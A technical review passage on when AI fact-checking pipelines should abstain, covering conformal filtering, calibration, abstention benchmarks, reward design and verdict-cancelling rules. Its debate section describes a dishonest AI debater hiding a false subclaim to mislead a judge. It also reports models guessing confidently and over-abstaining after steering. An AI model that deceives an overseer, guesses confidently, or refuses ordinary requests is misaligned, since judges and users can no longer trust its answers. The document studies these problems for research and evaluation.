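Suppose a claim is true only if all five of its parts are true. If four parts are true and the verifier labels each one correctly 95% of the time, it labels all four as supported 81% of the time. The fifth label decides the verdict in those cases, so the verifier should give that label only if it is at least 88% likely to be right. Now suppose instead that five independent labels, each 80% reliable, answer the same question and the majority wins. The fifth label decides the verdict only when the other four split evenly, which happens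 15% of the time, and the formula gives a threshold of 35%. The more likely of two answers is always at least 50% likely to be right, which is above that threshold, so in this case the verifier should never ask a person for help.

The threshold can also change while the pipeline runs. Once the verifier has refuted one part under a strict "and", no later label can change the verdict, so the remaining parts are worth checking carefully only if someone will read the individual labels. In a chain, an early answer such as the name of *Interstellar*'s director affects every later step, so it should have a stricter threshold than a detail near the end.

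If nobody follows up on a blank, it does its damage through the verdict, as a wrong label does, so the threshold for answering depends on the ratio of the two kinds of damage. If a blank spoils the verdict half as often as a wrong label does, the verifier should answer whenever it is at least 50% confident, however decisive the part is. A stricter threshold for decisive parts makes sense when a blank leads to another search or a human check, or when the pipeline can return "unresolved" and doing so causes only modest damage.

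### Labels, probabilities and alternatives

An ideal combiner has no need of abstention if it receives accurate probabilities, as explained earlier. A threshold also has a weakness of its own, because it examines each part separately and can miss doubts that add up. The table compares two claims under a strict "and", with probabilities that each part is true:

| What the verifier passes on | Three parts at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 | Ten parts at 0.9 each |
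|---|---|---|
| A bare label for each part | Accept | Accept |
| A label, or "unverified" below 0.8 | Unresolved | Accept |
| Probabilities, which the combiner multiplies | 49% chance of being true | 35% chance of being true |

Only the probabilities show that the second claim is more doubtful than the first. The system still accepts it because all of its parts clear the cut-off.

Multiplying the parts' probabilities assumes that the parts are independent. Without that assumption, if ten parts are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if the parts are always all true or all false together, and 0 if there is always exactly one false part. You can't tell these cases apart from the separate probabilities.

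When a step produces an answer instead of a label, it can pass on several candidates. Suppose a system is unsure whether *Interstellar*'s director was Christopher Nolan or his brother Jonathan, who co-wrote the film. Abstaining stops the chain, and the system may pick the wrong brother if it has to choose. If it passes on both names, it finds at the next step that both were born in London, so the claim that the director was born in Canada is false whichever brother directed the film. The drawback is that the combinations multiply. Three candidates at each of four steps make 81 chains to check.

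*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a pipeline that passes several candidate verdicts from one stage to the next. It retrieves 24 Wikipedia passages for a claim, then has a language model write 16 verdicts, each from a random selection of up to 16 passages and with different sampling settings. A natural language inference model scores each candidate by how strongly the passages support or contradict the claim, and by how well the verdict and its citations match those passages. Another program turns each candidate's scores into a confidence value, and the pipeline picks the candidate with the highest value. If that candidate's confidence is below 0.60 or its verifier score is below 0.55, the pipeline answers "uncertain".

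The full system was 84.7% accurate on claims from FEVER. Accuracy was 78.8% with only one candidate, and 76.2% with 16 candidates but no verifier to choose between them. The alternatives therefore helped only because a later stage could distinguish between them. Checking one claim took about 21 seconds, most of it spent writing the candidates.

### Removing claims to meet an error rate

The damage from a wrong label or a "don't know" is often hard to estimate, and a developer may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off that meets such a rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to language models' answers. The system splits an answer into sub-claims, scores its confidence in each one, and removes those below the cut-off.

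The system sets the cut-off using *n* answers whose sub-claims someone has already checked. For each answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at and above which all the remaining sub-claims are correct. It sorts these *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest. For a target error rate *α*, it uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up to a whole number.

With 99 checked answers and a target of 10%, that is the 90th number. A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off. If the new answer comes from the same source as the others, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them, and so has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th number. In general,

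probability that everything left is correct ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds however poor the confidence scores are, though with poor scores the system has to remove more sub-claims. It also doesn't require errors on different sub-claims to be independent. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments with GPT-4, the system kept most of the sub-claims, while the share of biographies with no errors rose from 30% to 80% and the share of fully correct answers to maths problems rose from 75% to 95%.

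The guarantee is an average over many answers, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is correct. An empty answer also counts as error-free, and the method doesn't penalize removing content. That matters when the input is a claim to verify. If a system dropped the passenger count from the Germanwings post, the rest would be correct, but the system would have verified a different claim from the one posted.

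The new answers also have to resemble the checked ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested this by replacing some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones that another model had written. Factuality fell sharply, to below the target. Setting a very high target could bring it back up, but this removed much of the content.

### Claims that depend on one another

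Removing sub-claims one at a time can break an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) points out that in the standard proof that √2 is irrational, the step "*p*² is even" follows from "*p*² = 2*q*²". If a filter removes "*p*² = 2*q*²" and keeps "*p*² is even", the remaining step may be true but has no justification.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining step to follow from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. They had GPT-4o draw a graph showing which steps rely on which. For each possible risk cut-off, their method removes the steps above it and then every step that depends on a removed one. It then applies the conformal procedure to these pruned arguments to set the final cut-off.

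On competition maths problems, the method left 90% of solutions free of errors and gaps while keeping close to 80% of the steps. Mohri and Hashimoto's original filter missed its target under this stricter definition. Applying that filter and then removing unsupported steps produced coherent solutions but overshot the target, removing more than necessary.

An error-free solution can still be of little use if it lacks the final answer. At a target error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original filter. When an early step fails, filtering also removes everything that depends on it, often including the answer.

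Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested whether the pruned solutions were useful to the next stage, by giving them back to the model and asking it to fill in the gaps. The model's error rate on the original questions was 28%. These are the error rates after it completed the pruned solutions:

| Target error rate | Pruned with dependencies | Pruned one claim at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
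| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

The model gets a second attempt in both columns, so the second attempt alone can't explain the difference between them. A gap did less harm when the content around it still made sense, and the difference was largest at the strictest target, where the filter removes the most.

The weak point is the dependency graph, which GPT-4o had trouble drawing for long solutions. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. Another difficulty is getting reliable labels for which steps are correct. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) also selects a set of steps that includes everything they depend on, but it uses a language model that has seen the official solution to label which steps are correct. Its guarantee is therefore about agreement with that model's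 labels, including any mistaken ones.

### Probabilities in a debate

Stating a probability can also protect a verifier from an opponent who chooses the parts. In the AI safety method called "debate", two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a human judge to settle directly. In the recursive version, one debater splits a claim into parts and says they are all true, the other picks a part to challenge, and they repeat this until a part is simple enough for the judge to settle.

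In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater exploits this. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and the debater says it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which without factoring the number. The challenger has to guess, and will usually pick a true one.

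Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The "prover" still splits the claim, but the "estimator" only gives probabilities:

1. The estimator states the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts and says whether the stated probability is too high, too low or about right.
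3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the parts. These imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one part, and the process repeats with that part as the claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new figure.

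If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being the false one. The prover will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little. The estimator can therefore express that one part is wrong without knowing which. To do so, it must give probabilities for combinations of parts, because multiplying ten separate figures of 90% would give a 35% chance that all the parts are true, when the chance is zero.

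For an honest prover to win, the argument must also be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each part's answer changes with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*, whatever the pattern of changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority is lost only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed. If a random quarter are flawed, each favourable study has a 25% chance of changing and the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* is 4.

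A strict "and" is much less stable. If all *q* parts are true and a random one becomes false, each part has only a 1/*q* chance of changing, but the conclusion is certain to change, so *ρ* equals *q*. This makes *ρ* high for a long proof and low for a conclusion with many overlapping pieces of evidence. Since *ρ* measures the most that small doubts about the parts can move the verdict, it is a worst-case version of the earlier point about decisive parts.

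Stability affects usefulness but not safety. The estimator can still beat an unstable false argument, but an honest prover may lose with an unstable true one because the protocol can't distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical parts to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for less exact evidence. Stability also affects how many debates training needs to get a useful signal. That number grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. For three rounds, this power is 64 when *ρ* is 4 and 1,000 when *ρ* is 10.

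These theorems have not yet been tested in experiments on language models. They describe average payoffs rather than individual verdicts. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional part, so a claim can have only a few parts at each level. The definition of stability comes from a revised version of the paper, because an earlier definition led to an error in the main theorem.

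### A pipeline that abstains by confidence

*Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a pipeline that checks scientific claims condition by condition. A language model writes the conditions for each claim, usually two to four, and marks about two-thirds of them as critical. For each condition, a natural language inference model scores every sentence of evidence for support and contradiction, and the pipeline keeps the highest score of each kind. It labels the condition contradicted if the contradiction score passes a fixed threshold, supported if only the support score does, and missing evidence if neither does. The last step applies a confidence threshold.

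The pipeline was tested on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts. The aggregation rules consider only the critical conditions:

| Critical conditions | SciFact verdict | PubMedQA answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contradicted | Refuted | No |
| All supported | Supported | Yes |
| Some supported, the rest missing | Not enough information | Yes |
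| All missing | Not enough information | Maybe |

For each critical condition, the pipeline takes the absolute difference between the support and contradiction scores. It uses the largest difference as its confidence when deciding whether to give the verdict. The confidence therefore comes from the most certain condition, even when a different one determines the verdict. For example, if the differences for three conditions are 0.93, 0.10 and 0.05, with the first clearly supported and evidence missing for the other two, the SciFact verdict is "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.93.

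The researchers chose this measure because one clear contradiction should be enough for a confident refutation. That is reasonable for "refuted", but "supported" requires every condition to hold, so its confidence should come from the weakest condition. They mention using the weakest condition as an alternative, but that would make a refutation look doubtful whenever some other condition was unclear. A better score would follow the aggregation rule, using the strongest contradiction for "refuted" and the weakest support for "supported".

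A risk–coverage curve shows how well such a score works. It plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. If the score is informative, the curve falls as the system answers less. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve stays flat, because abstaining at random removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion. These are some of the error rates:

| Dataset and model | All cases answered | 90% answered | 80% answered |
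|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Mistral Large | 0.595 | 0.549 | 0.506 |
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| PubMedQA, FLAN-T5 | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

According to the paper's summary of its results, abstaining reduced error substantially on both datasets, often by half. The paper's figures don't support this for PubMedQA, where all six models had higher error rates at 80% and 90% coverage than at full coverage. With FLAN-T5, the pipeline was wrong on about 35% of the questions it declined to answer and 46% of those it answered. The figures are consistent with a sample of about 200 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The six models also share the same questions and inference model, so their results aren't independent, but they give no sign that abstaining helped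 at these coverage levels.

On SciFact, the error rate did fall, from about 60% to 51%, which is almost as far as it could. If 60.5% of answers are wrong, dropping a fifth of all answers can lower the error rate to 50.6% at best, and only if every dropped answer was wrong. A result this close to perfect is suspicious, and the tests with parts of the pipeline switched off may explain it.

With the evidence check off, the pipeline always gave its default answer, "not enough information", and scored 100% on SciFact. When it had to give a definite answer every time, it scored 0%. Both results would follow if "not enough information" were the correct label for every test claim. The macro-F1 scores are also consistent with this. A system that labels 39.5% of such claims correctly would have an F1 of 0.566 on "not enough information" and zero on the other two labels, which averages to the published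 0.189. SciFact does contain supported and refuted claims, so something probably went wrong in selecting or loading the test claims.

If so, every definite verdict was wrong, and the fall in error shows only that definite verdicts had lower confidence than "not enough information". Even that is puzzling, because the published formula should usually give definite verdicts higher confidence. The SciFact results are therefore poor evidence that abstention helps.

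In the PubMedQA tests, which are more informative, forcing a definite answer changed accuracy little, from 35% to 34% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 39.5% with Mistral Large. Removing the step that splits the questions raised accuracy to 55% with both models, so splitting did far more harm there than forcing an answer.

### What a confidence score has to do

A threshold works only if right answers score higher than wrong ones more often than not. *Knowing When Not to Answer* calls a score "rank-calibrated" if answers in any lower confidence band are wrong at least as often as those above it. It proves that raising the threshold on such a score never increases the error rate among answered cases. The proof is sound, but the condition has to be checked on data, and the PubMedQA figures don't satisfy it.

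Confidence scores only need to rank labels well if developers set the cut-off on labelled examples, as in conformal methods. Chow's rule and the multiplication of probabilities also need the scores to be accurate, because they treat each score as the probability that a label is right. Suppose a verifier reports confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for three groups of labels that are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time. The scores rank the groups correctly, but all three groups would pass a cut-off of 0.9, including the two that are right less than 90% of the time.

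Dixit and Pandey's pipeline shows how much correcting a verifier's scores can help. They measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. When the verifier chose among the candidates, accuracy on FEVER rose by about a point, but the Brier score worsened from 0.093 to 0.161. The verifier's scores were useful for comparing candidates but were not probabilities. A simple statistical model, fitted to 10,000 labelled examples, converted them into probabilities and lowered the Brier score to 0.083. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84.7%, partly because the cut-off for "uncertain" was then better placed.

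They also examined 250 errors. Confidence was appropriately low when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous. Failed searches were the most common cause of error and also produced the most overconfident errors, typically when they returned a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. The confidence model's score depends on how well the claim, the verdict and the retrieved passages agree, and all three can agree even when the page is about the wrong subject.

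A usable confidence score therefore has to include doubt about the evidence as well as doubt about how to read it. Calibrating the score on claims where the pipeline did its own searching would lower average confidence to the right level, but identifying the bad cases would require a separate check that each page is about the right subject.

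## Whether language models abstain when they should

A confidence threshold helps only if a verifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Language models signal uncertainty in several ways, and each can be unreliable. Most of the evidence comes from tests on single questions. Two of the tests below, a review of hospital records and a game of Minesweeper, involve many steps, but they score only the final outcome, not the intermediate labels.

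### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one, such as "85% confident". The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match the model's accuracy.

A developer can also read the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. If the label is a single word, these include the probability of "supported". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why these probabilities tend to start out roughly calibrated. A model first learns to predict text, and if it gave its favoured responses too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions. Later training can undo this calibration. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the loss to fine-tuning that sharpens the probabilities, and to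 training on human ratings that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

A third method asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The percentages of right and wrong answers follow from the published scores:

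| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one. If a wrong label does twice as much damage as a blank, the check reduces total damage for all four models. But samples can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did in *FinVeriQA*.

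Finally, training can teach a model to answer "don't know" by itself. The cut-off is then built into the model and depends on the training examples, as Qiu and colleagues' placeholder experiment showed.

### How the models of late 2026 perform

SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so it resembles checking a sub-claim against evidence. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Fine-tuning three open-weight models on the task reduced both wrong answers and needless abstentions.

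The same study shows that scores may not reflect differences in caution between models. The Gemini model matched the reference answer on 283 more questions than the Claude model, but it also answered 138 more of the unanswerable questions. The two models abstained needlessly about equally often. Most of the gap in matches came from Claude answers that didn't match the reference wording, some of which may have been right.

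Frontier models do much worse when the answer has to come from memory. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, another wrong option replaced the right answer. These are some of the results, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the published rates:

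| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as a mistake. That seems too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain even if the answer is on the list. With the right answer listed, Astra gave about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as in the earlier log-odds calculation, puts Astra well ahead. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained almost half the time and was right on only 59% of the questions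 it answered, so either its abstentions filtered out few mistakes or it knew less to begin with.

In the second column, removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only five percentage points across the eight models tested, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra's wrong answers rose from about 3% of its responses to 26%, so it often chose a wrong option when the right one was missing. A pipeline that passes a list of candidate answers between stages runs the same risk if the list omits the right one. No expert reviewed the questions, though, and some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

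### Abstention at the end of an investigation

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in a longer task. AI agents searched real, anonymised hospital records to answer 750 questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They could answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". In the kidney example, "no" requires at least two blood measurements within the 48 hours. With fewer, an injury could have gone unnoticed, so the right answer is "lack of data".

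The study defines two error rates:

- Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases on which the system answers "yes" or "no".
- Over-abstention is the share of cases with a definite answer on which the system answers "indeterminate".

Over-commitment ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% across 16 systems, and over-abstention from 7.3% to 16.5%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Calibration error |
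|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 30.7% | 10.8% | 0.046 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 0.194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 0.256 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 0.191 |

The problem is as much which cases the systems abstain on as how often they abstain. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little, because its over-commitment rate exceeds its over-abstention rate. But the published percentages fit 150 indeterminate cases and 600 definite ones, so Claude Opus 5 wrongly committed on 48 cases and wrongly abstained on 63. It abstained about 165 times, more than the 150 times it should have, and only about 62% of those abstentions were on indeterminate cases. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases. If only 5% of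 cases were indeterminate and the two error rates stayed the same, about a quarter of its abstentions would be correct.

The reference verdicts came mostly from a majority vote of three AI systems that had the full marking criteria. Two of the three used models that the benchmark also tests: GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest over-commitment. Clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts they checked, but with only 18 of the 24 two-to-one verdicts.

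The last column shows calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across ten bands of stated confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The Claude models did best. The three Gemini models did worst, and used only a few distinct confidence values. But a low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score. A system that was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% would have an error of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

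In one case, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen. According to the record, nobody had tested the fluid, so an infection could be neither confirmed nor excluded, and the correct answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was the only one to mention that a likely cause had not been investigated, but it was still "no", with 88% confidence. The three systems that answered correctly stated confidences of 0%, 50% and 95%.

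### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the evidence

A verifier might abstain because it is unsure which label is right or because it is sure that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that these cases need different signals. It sorted questions into answerable ones that the model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Common methods put a threshold on uncertainty about the answer, measured by the top probability or by "semantic entropy", which is how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Separating answerable from unanswerable questions took a different signal in all five models tested (2 to 14 billion parameters). The pattern also held for real users' questions that rested on false assumptions.

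This helps explain why a verifier can be confidently wrong about related but insufficient passages. Its uncertainty between labels may be low, so a threshold on that uncertainty won't make it abstain. A separate check can test whether the evidence is sufficient before the verifier judges what it shows. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model for this check, and also grades each answer as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. Together, the two results can show whether a wrong answer came from insufficient evidence or from misreading sufficient evidence. Such checks need care, since one of the paper's printed prompts swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient".

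Evidence can also be sufficient to answer a question but false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. Depending on the condition, the passages were supportive, degraded but still usable, missing the answer, or misleading, with a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. The instructions told the models to abstain in the last two conditions. As the title states, prompting the models to abstain failed when the passages were misleading.

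The failure isn't surprising, because a well-made false passage contains no sign that it is false. That is why two of the five methods tested also had the model answer from memory, for comparison.

### When doubt does not reach the answer

In the liver case, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the gap in the evidence but ignored it in its verdict. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern more widely in older models. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including some with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is not given.

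To isolate the effect of training models to reason before answering, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less often on average, even on maths and science questions with key information removed. Allowing one of them up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse.

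The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of their final answers. A pipeline could look for these doubts, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted them as abstentions, they also got more false alarms. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. The language model that graded the responses agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences in scores are weak evidence that one model abstains better than another.

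*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often don't state this in their answers. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. All the models in the Arctic test used high reasoning effort, yet they abstained 0% to 63% of the time when the right answer was listed, so reasoning doesn't by itself make abstention rare.

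### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train and select models on such scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

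The incentive to guess is especially strong for a verifier with two labels. A blind guess at someone's birthday is right once in 365 times, while a blind choice between "supported" and "refuted" is right half the time if both are equally common. Adding a third label, "not enough information", only partly removes the incentive, because that label counts as correct when the evidence is insufficient but not when the evidence is clear and the verifier is unsure how to read it.

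The repair is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) This is Chow's rule with the cost of abstaining set at 1 − *t*.

Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question so a model can adjust its caution. In the 2026 experiment, the four models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

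The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when one point was deducted for each wrong answer, the check raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Similarly, a developer who picks the verifier with the highest labelling accuracy for a pipeline may be picking the one that guesses most.

### Training models to abstain

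Developers can build the same incentives into training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while one given with 10% confidence costs only 0.01. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model gains by stating its confidence accurately. The reward is then *p*² on average, so it still pays to find the answer most likely to be right. A developer can set a threshold on *q* afterwards.

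Another approach rewards abstention directly, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value *c* in between for abstaining. In principle, the model should learn to answer only when *p* is above *c*. But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that standard reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain every time. Once it abstains on nearly every attempt, too few successes remain for it to learn from. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

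(1 − *c*) log *P*(right) + *c* log(1 − *P*(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the model remains under pressure to solve problems.

Researchers used GracefulRL to train one small Qwen model to follow instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of problems solved by 3.1 percentage points. GracefulRL solved more problems than RLCR with a threshold at the same error rates.

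The model was still overconfident by the standard of its own reward. At least 79.1% of its original answers were wrong, so it can have solved at most 17.8% of the problems in cautious mode, and at most two-thirds of the answers it gave there were right. Under the simple reward, the cautious setting of *c* = 0.8 would call for at least 80% to be right. The new objective may partly explain the gap. If a model solves a problem with a probability *p* below *c*, and can't distinguish its correct attempts from its wrong ones, the objective is highest when it answers (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, it should still guess on a quarter of attempts.

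The training carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the cautious setting had an abstention F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. In Minesweeper, where a model reveals one square at a time and can avoid further risk, rewarding a safe but unfinished game raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4% of games and lowered losses to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions from which it could still win. The Minesweeper result is the closest of these training results to a pipeline, because each decision affects the next.

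Other methods improve abstention on single questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, and it matched or beat much larger models that lacked this training. A pipeline could use that explanation to direct its next search. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a gain from rewarding efficient reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning can hurt.

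Changing how often a model abstains seems fairly easy. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. Making a model abstain only when it should is harder. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) pushed models towards abstaining by adjusting their internal activity while they ran, without training. The abstention rate rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on three sets of questions that called for abstention, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on ordinary conversation. For example, when asked "Hey man, what's up?", a Llama model replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

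## When abstaining loses more than it saves

A needless abstention discards a verdict that might have been right. In ordinary accuracy, it counts the same as a wrong answer, which overstates the harm if abstaining does less damage, but the harm is rarely zero. The best evidence on its size comes from two November 2026 studies by one research group. One examines rules that cancel a model's verdicts, and the other compares models that differ in how readily they decide.

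### Rules that cancel verdicts

In the pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues, a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters acts as the judge. It gives a verdict on each claim and marks whether each passage supports or refutes it. A program then applies four rules, and replaces any verdict that breaks one with "not enough information":

- Stance alignment. To answer "supported" or "refuted", the judge must have marked one or more passages the same way, with a confidence of at least 0.6.
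- Attribution review. If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when.
- Conflict declaration. The judge must answer "conflicting evidence" if it marked passages on both sides, and may not do so otherwise.
- Coverage. A "supported" verdict needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.

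The researchers ran the pipeline on 293 claims, using small collections of passages that annotators had selected. The coverage rule never came into play. The other three cancelled 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Verdicts cancelled | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong both times | Pays if an abstention costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
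| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | any cost up to 1 |
| All three | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0.74 |

The last column comes from a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a needless abstention costs *c* and a right answer costs nothing. Cancelling ten correct verdicts then costs 10*c*. Five cancellations turned a wrong verdict into the right answer, which saves 1 each, and nine turned a wrong verdict into a needless abstention, which saves 1 − *c* each. The rules pay when

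10*c* < 5 + 9(1 − *c*)

which simplifies to *c* < 14/19 ≈ 0.74.

Accuracy counts a blank the same as a wrong label (*c* = 1), and by that measure the rules did harm, since correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. If a blank does half the damage of a wrong label, as in the simple theory, the three rules together were still worth having, although the attribution review was not. The other two rules alone would be worth having at any *c* up to 1.

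The attribution review did badly partly because a list of verbs triggers it. It examined a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and rejected a correct refutation. It also examined "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program treated "states" as a verb. A developer could fix this fairly easily, but only after noticing it, and the fault looked like a judge that abstained too often in the pipeline's overall accuracy.

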